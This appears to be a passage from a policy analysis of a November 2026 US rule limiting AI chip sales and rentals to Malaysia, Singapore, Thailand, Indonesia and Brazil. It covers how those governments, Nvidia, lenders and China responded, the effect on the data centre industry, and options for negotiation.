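The administration can reply that it controls direct sales much more closely, through the volume cap and other licence conditions of January 2026. According to the Federal Register notice, the exporter must also certify that the sale will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for the United States. Smugglers meet none of these conditions, and the United States learns little about who gets their chips.

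The reply is strongest on newer chips. A B200 has more than twice the H200's processing power and is well above the limit for case-by-case sales to China. A Chinese developer that cannot buy B200s could still have rented thousands of them in Malaysia before November. Stopping such rentals is consistent with selling China older chips, and is what Moolenaar's phrase "most advanced" suggests.

The reply is much less convincing for H100s and H200s. BIS could have limited the five-country licences to chips too powerful for direct sale to China, so that Malaysian and Brazilian buyers needed permission only for the chips Washington most wants to protect. Officials might object that smuggled H200s would add to China's legal supply and get around the cap on it. That is a good reason to keep punishing smugglers and to check large orders, but a weak reason to make a university in São Paulo apply for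 a licence to buy a single server.

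## November and December 2026: how the five countries, companies and China responded

The Southeast Asian governments objected less to the November rule than the European Commission had to the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas. Within two days, Malaysia told its data centres to comply and Singapore offered to help American inspectors. The rule hurt businesses sooner, as suppliers reportedly stopped shipping servers to four of the five countries and banks held back loans.

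### Malaysia complies first and asks questions later

Malaysia's position had begun to shift before the rule came out. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no formal request from abroad (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Three days later the ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether chips had left the country.

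BIS released the rule on 16 November. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that on 18 November Johari said data centres should comply and that the rule would give investors "clear direction". Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reported that on the same day he was still asking American officials how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties. The ministry planned to inform all 117 approved data centre projects once it had official answers. The question about third parties matters most to operators because the answer determines which Chinese customers they can keep.

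Johari also said Malaysia had received no evidence that data centre tenants had re-exported chips illegally, and he asked to see the shipping documents. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. The next day a deputy minister promised to review chip shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The review will be difficult because Malaysia does not have good records of who imported the chips.

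Malaysia reacted within a day when BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November. Its investment agency, MIDA, was to advise every data centre not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). This went further than the blacklisting, which mainly requires a licence to supply the companies with American goods. The Malaysian government also said that PT Megaspeed International, one of three companies the US had listed under Malaysia, was neither a Malaysian company nor a data centre tenant there. Tan describes it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

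On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would still let companies from China or elsewhere invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He had already told President Trump this in Manila.

Anwar described the American condition as a requirement that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but the November rule contains no such requirement. It restricts AI chips going into Malaysia and keeps an exception for manufacturers. Anwar may have misunderstood the rule or been describing a demand from the wider trade talks. His statement is therefore better evidence of what Malaysia wants to protect than of the exact terms it has agreed to.

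Anwar's refusal may not cause an immediate conflict, because the rule does not stop a Chinese company from building a chip factory in Malaysia. A Chinese-owned data centre in Johor would be a harder case, because its owner would need an American licence to get Nvidia chips, and Malaysia cannot grant one even if it welcomes the investment.

By 6 December Anwar had ordered Johari and the second finance minister to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them, as The Straits Times reported in *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). He warned that tens of thousands of workers could be affected, though the ministers had only just been told to assess the impact. The manufacturing exception should protect many of these jobs. Johari had told data centres to comply almost three weeks before Anwar's order, so Malaysia accepted the rule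 before it knew the economic effects.

### Singapore offers to let the Americans check

On 16 November a Singapore government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that two ministries also said they were studying the rule and looking for ways to give Singapore's businesses "trusted access" to the chips.

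Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a more concrete offer the next day, saying the government could help American officials check how companies in Singapore were using chips if the United States had concerns (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Wong expected some effect on the trade passing through Singapore but thought the country could manage it. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there. The licence requirement depends on where chips go, so a server delivered to Japan should not need a licence just because Nvidia billed it to Singapore.

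Also on 17 November, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology, but this did not exempt any Singaporean buyer from the restrictions.

A week later Wong said Singapore would not enforce American export controls but was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to Wong Pei Ting (2026), in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. This lets Singapore keep its principle that it enforces only its own laws and those of the United Nations. The mechanism could still be more useful to BIS than a formal promise to adopt American rules, because American inspectors have no powers of their own in Singapore and an agreed procedure could get them into a data centre quickly.

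The prime minister also repeated the complaint that the United States had not given Singapore all the information it had requested about Megaspeed. Inspections would help Washington find out what is happening in Singapore but would not give Singapore the missing American records.

### Thailand expects American investors to protect it

Thai officials were the least worried. The Board of Investment, which approves and promotes large projects, said the rule would not affect Thailand because its approved projects were transparent and its main digital investors were American, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reported that the central bank forecast a limited impact under certain conditions.

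The board's argument has a sound basis, because the rule exempts buyers with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. But the board exists to attract investors, so it also has a reason to reassure them. The exemption protects Thailand's total investment better than it protects Thai companies, so the country could end up with as many data centres as it planned but with fewer of them owned by Thais. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that the rule could raise data centre costs and give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators.

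The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a think tank, was more cautious. In early December it warned that the rule would disrupt a pipeline of data centre projects worth 750 billion baht, according to a second Bangkokbiznews report (2026). That figure is the value of the whole pipeline, not an estimate of what Thailand will lose. TDRI sorted the risks into three groups by how much projects depend on the technology and how close they are to Chinese companies. The institute and the board may both be right, because an American company's data centre near Bangkok can go ahead while a neighbouring project with a Chinese tenant loses its chips.

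### Security ties did not bring an exemption

The list includes Thailand, a US treaty ally; Singapore, which lets American warships and military aircraft use its bases; and Brazil, which the United States named a major non-NATO ally in 2019, a status that brings easier access to military equipment. Malaysia and Indonesia, which belong to no American alliance, are also on the list. The Philippines, another US treaty ally, is not on it.

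Washington evidently judged the chip trade separately from defence. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop smuggling, since military cooperation does not prevent resellers from diverting chips. But these governments gained no protection from the rule by cooperating militarily, which may make them less willing to help the United States in future. In their public remarks on the rule, neither Wong nor Anwar threatened to reduce security cooperation, and Wong said Singapore was working very closely with the US administration.

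Indonesia has reason to side with Malaysia because Chinese demand has funded data centres in both countries. Anwar hoped to raise the matter with President Prabowo Subianto and wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to take a common position. Brazil, the only listed country in its region, has no such group of neighbours to negotiate alongside.

### Nvidia reportedly stops shipments

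The server makers Dell and Super Micro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which relayed a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources. The halt covered servers with Nvidia's most advanced chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and nobody knew how long the halt would last. Two days earlier, Thailand Business News' *Southeast Asia’s AI Data Centre Boom Faces Nvidia Supply Disruptions* (2026) had also described disrupted shipments to the region.

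The new licence requirement would explain part of such a halt. The halt would go further than the rule requires if Nvidia also held back servers for American companies, which are exempt. Nvidia had good reason to be cautious in late November, because investigators were examining its sales to Megaspeed and Congress was about to question its chief executive. It may have preferred to delay lawful shipments rather than risk breaking the rule.

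Operators with Chinese customers must also get a licence by 17 February 2027. An executive at one cloud company told the *Financial Times* that nobody knew how to apply, and described "sheer chaos in the region". This was probably an exaggeration, because BIS already has an application process for exports. But the confusion is understandable, since an operator that bought its chips two years ago is not exporting anything, yet must now ask permission to keep serving a customer under an existing contract.

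Teoh reports that before the rule, Nvidia required its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. A partner with 10,000 H100s could therefore have followed Nvidia's policy and still rented about 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times what the new rule allows without a licence.

### Losses so far

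Share prices are the clearest measure of the response, but some fell before the rule was released. YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's cloud partners in Malaysia, lost 5.5 billion ringgit, an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November, when investors were worried about YTL's dealings with Megaspeed and about expected restrictions. On 17 November, the first day of trading after BIS released the rule, shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). That was the day's low, so the lasting loss may have been smaller.

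Banks had also pulled back before BIS released the rule, partly because of what they expected it to contain. By 13 November, banking executives had told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for the US government to clarify its policy. One investment banker said lenders would avoid any company under US investigation.

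The best-documented loss of credit since the rule concerns Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Two people told the *Financial Times* that some bankers who had agreed to finance the project had stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, TechSpot reported. At roughly $50,000 per chip including the server, $500 million would pay for about 10,000 chips, far more than an operator can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The lenders' caution makes sense because they could not know whether BIS would approve the business that was supposed to repay the loan.

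The credit has stalled, but the banks still have the money and may lend it to Aolani or another borrower once the licensing process is clearer. A delay of several months can still be expensive for a company that has already leased a building or reserved electricity.

Malaysia's data centre boom was also slowing before the scandal. Approved data centre investment came to 95.8 billion ringgit in the first half of 2026, according to Teoh, and 123.5 billion in the first nine months, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). If both figures cover the same kinds of project, approvals fell from an average of about 48 billion ringgit a quarter in the first half to about 28 billion in the third quarter. Approvals are uneven, so one weak quarter is little evidence of a trend. But The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also noted that the industry had already faced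 doubts about financing and returns. If investment falls in 2027, the rule will not be the only cause.

### What forecasters expect

An unnamed person in Shanghai who used to manage a data centre project in Malaysia told Mustaffa that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity might never be built because of the rules. This is a guess, and the same source said that operators often reserve far more electricity than they need, because a low price is worth more to them than the penalty for not using the power. Some of the capacity that disappears would therefore not have been built even without the rules.

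Much of Malaysia's data centre pipeline may be speculative. Johari said the country's 117 data centres had a combined maximum electricity demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Only 55 were operating in November, and Teoh put Malaysia's existing capacity at 1,400 megawatts. The two figures may measure different things, but the gap is large enough that investors could cancel many plans without closing any working data centres.

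Forecasts also depend on how much of the business is Chinese, and estimates vary widely. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's existing capacity serves the Chinese market, but this is an informed guess because Malaysian rules do not require operators to disclose their end users. For Southeast Asia as a whole, Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) put the share of capacity linked to China at 32 to 63 per cent. The regional average is of little use to a bank deciding whether to finance a particular building, because the bank needs to know that building's actual tenants.

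Not every data centre with Chinese tenants is at risk. Industry sources told Mustaffa that Malaysian data centres also host social media and online shopping, for which Chinese companies may not need the most advanced chips. Some of this work also falls under the rule's exemption for recommender systems. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, said that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". He expected projects to have trouble raising money if they depended heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply. His forecast is more believable than one of general collapse, and it fits what lenders reportedly did to Aolani.

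### China threatens countermeasures

China responded on 17 November. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, but neither ministry specified what it would do.

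Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the warning came only days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. China had reason to keep its threat vague until then, since a specific one would have been harder to trade away or drop. The commerce ministry also said it hoped to resolve the dispute through consultation. Both ministries accused the United States of interfering in trade between China and other countries, but they did not threaten Malaysia or Singapore for complying. Punishing them would have weakened China's argument that Washington was the one coercing them.

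Chinese AI developers could lose a lot. TechSpot reports that the leading laboratories still depend heavily on Nvidia chips for their main models, especially in the early stage of training, which takes the most computing power. The rule's limit on rentals also restricts this stage most.

If Chinese customers use half of Malaysia's existing capacity, they have 700 megawatts. If only a fifth of that power goes to AI chips and each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and cooling, they are using about 100,000 H100s in Malaysia alone. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The assumed fifth could be much too high or too low, but rented computing is clearly large enough to matter.

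Developers would not lose all of it at once. Operators have until February to get licences, BIS may approve some of them, and Chinese companies may be able to buy H200s directly under the January 2026 policy. Developers would find Blackwell chips hardest to replace, because these are too powerful to be sold under that policy.

### Would partner states buy Chinese chips?

American companies have warned since 2024 that restricted countries would turn to Huawei. In May 2025, about a week after BIS warned companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project to run AI servers on them. The government withdrew the remarks the next day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

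The episode gives some support to both sides. Some people in Malaysia were interested in Chinese chips while buyers there could still get American ones without a licence. But the government backed away almost immediately, which suggests it did not want a dispute with Washington over a project of uncertain value.

Malaysia's dependence on the United States has since become more visible. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and mentioned a $15 billion Google project. According to MIDA, the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore. The United States is also Malaysia's largest export market. A Malaysian government that defied the chip rule would risk this investment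 and trade as well as its supply of chips.

Many data centres also have a commercial reason not to switch to Huawei chips. Chinese developers rent computing in Johor largely to use Nvidia chips that they cannot import. If the operators installed Huawei chips instead, those developers could use the same chips at home. Huawei chips would be more useful to a Malaysian bank or ministry that needed computing nearby and did not care who made the chips.

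More importantly, Huawei may not have enough chips to sell. In early 2025 it had few to spare. It has since overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, so its output has clearly grown. But the leading Chinese laboratories still prefer or need Nvidia chips. They may be short of Huawei chips or find them harder to use, and a foreign buyer would probably have the same problem.

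The evidence so far favours the claim that partners comply because they need American chips and markets. Malaysia and Singapore both offered to cooperate after the rule was issued, and neither government's leaders threatened to buy from China in the statements described here. But they made those statements within three weeks of the rule, and a data centre company takes much longer than that to choose a supplier, raise money and install thousands of chips. If licences take six months and Huawei can deliver in three, some buyers may switch to Huawei whatever their governments prefer.

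### What each side could offer

The United States could exempt countries that accept strict controls, much as it eased its rules for the UAE in July 2026. Singapore has asked for "trusted access", which seems to mean such an arrangement. Singapore could offer BIS regular inspections in return for quick approval of known buyers, such as banks and universities. The United States would give up little, because it could still require licences from unfamiliar companies.

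Malaysia would need to do more to earn the same terms. It could require companies to register imported AI chips and require data centres to disclose their end users, neither of which it does now. Washington could help by sharing the importers' names that Johari has asked for, since Malaysia cannot do much of the enforcement the United States wants without them. BIS will now get many of the names from licence applications, although confidentiality rules may limit what it can pass on.

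But an exemption is a good incentive only if governments know how to get one, and BIS has not published standards for removing a country from the list. Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration and allowed an American inspection of Megaspeed in 2025, but BIS still listed it. Malaysian officials might reasonably ask what they would gain from a tougher law, especially since the permit rule they adopted in 2025 at most delayed the licence requirement.

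Partner states can also cooperate selectively, as Anwar proposed. This works well for a factory that a Chinese company fills with Chinese equipment, where the United States has asked for less. It does not work for a data centre that needs Nvidia chips, because American law controls their supply whether or not Malaysia agrees. Malaysia could refuse to help Washington investigate Chinese tenants, but it would risk the penalties that BIS has threatened against governments that tolerate evasion.

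A common ASEAN position could give Malaysia more weight in these talks, and Malaysia has already begun discussing the matter with Singapore. But members' interests differ. The Philippines is not on the list and could attract companies that want to avoid Malaysia's delays. Vietnam has needed licences since 2023 and might want any relief to cover it too.

Companies can respond by building in another country. This would help a Japanese cloud company that wanted to serve local businesses in Southeast Asia, since it needs a licence to install H100s in Johor but not in Manila. It would not help a company that planned to rent thousands of H100s to a Chinese developer, because the limit on Chinese customers applies in every foreign country. That limit is the main problem for many of the projects now in trouble.

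Moving is also difficult for an honest operator, because land, a power connection and permits can take years to arrange, and the Commerce Secretary could add the new country to the list before the building is finished. The 62 approved Malaysian projects that were not yet operating in November could move more easily than the 55 that were. A smuggler needs only a new company and a warehouse, and could set up in an unlisted country within weeks.
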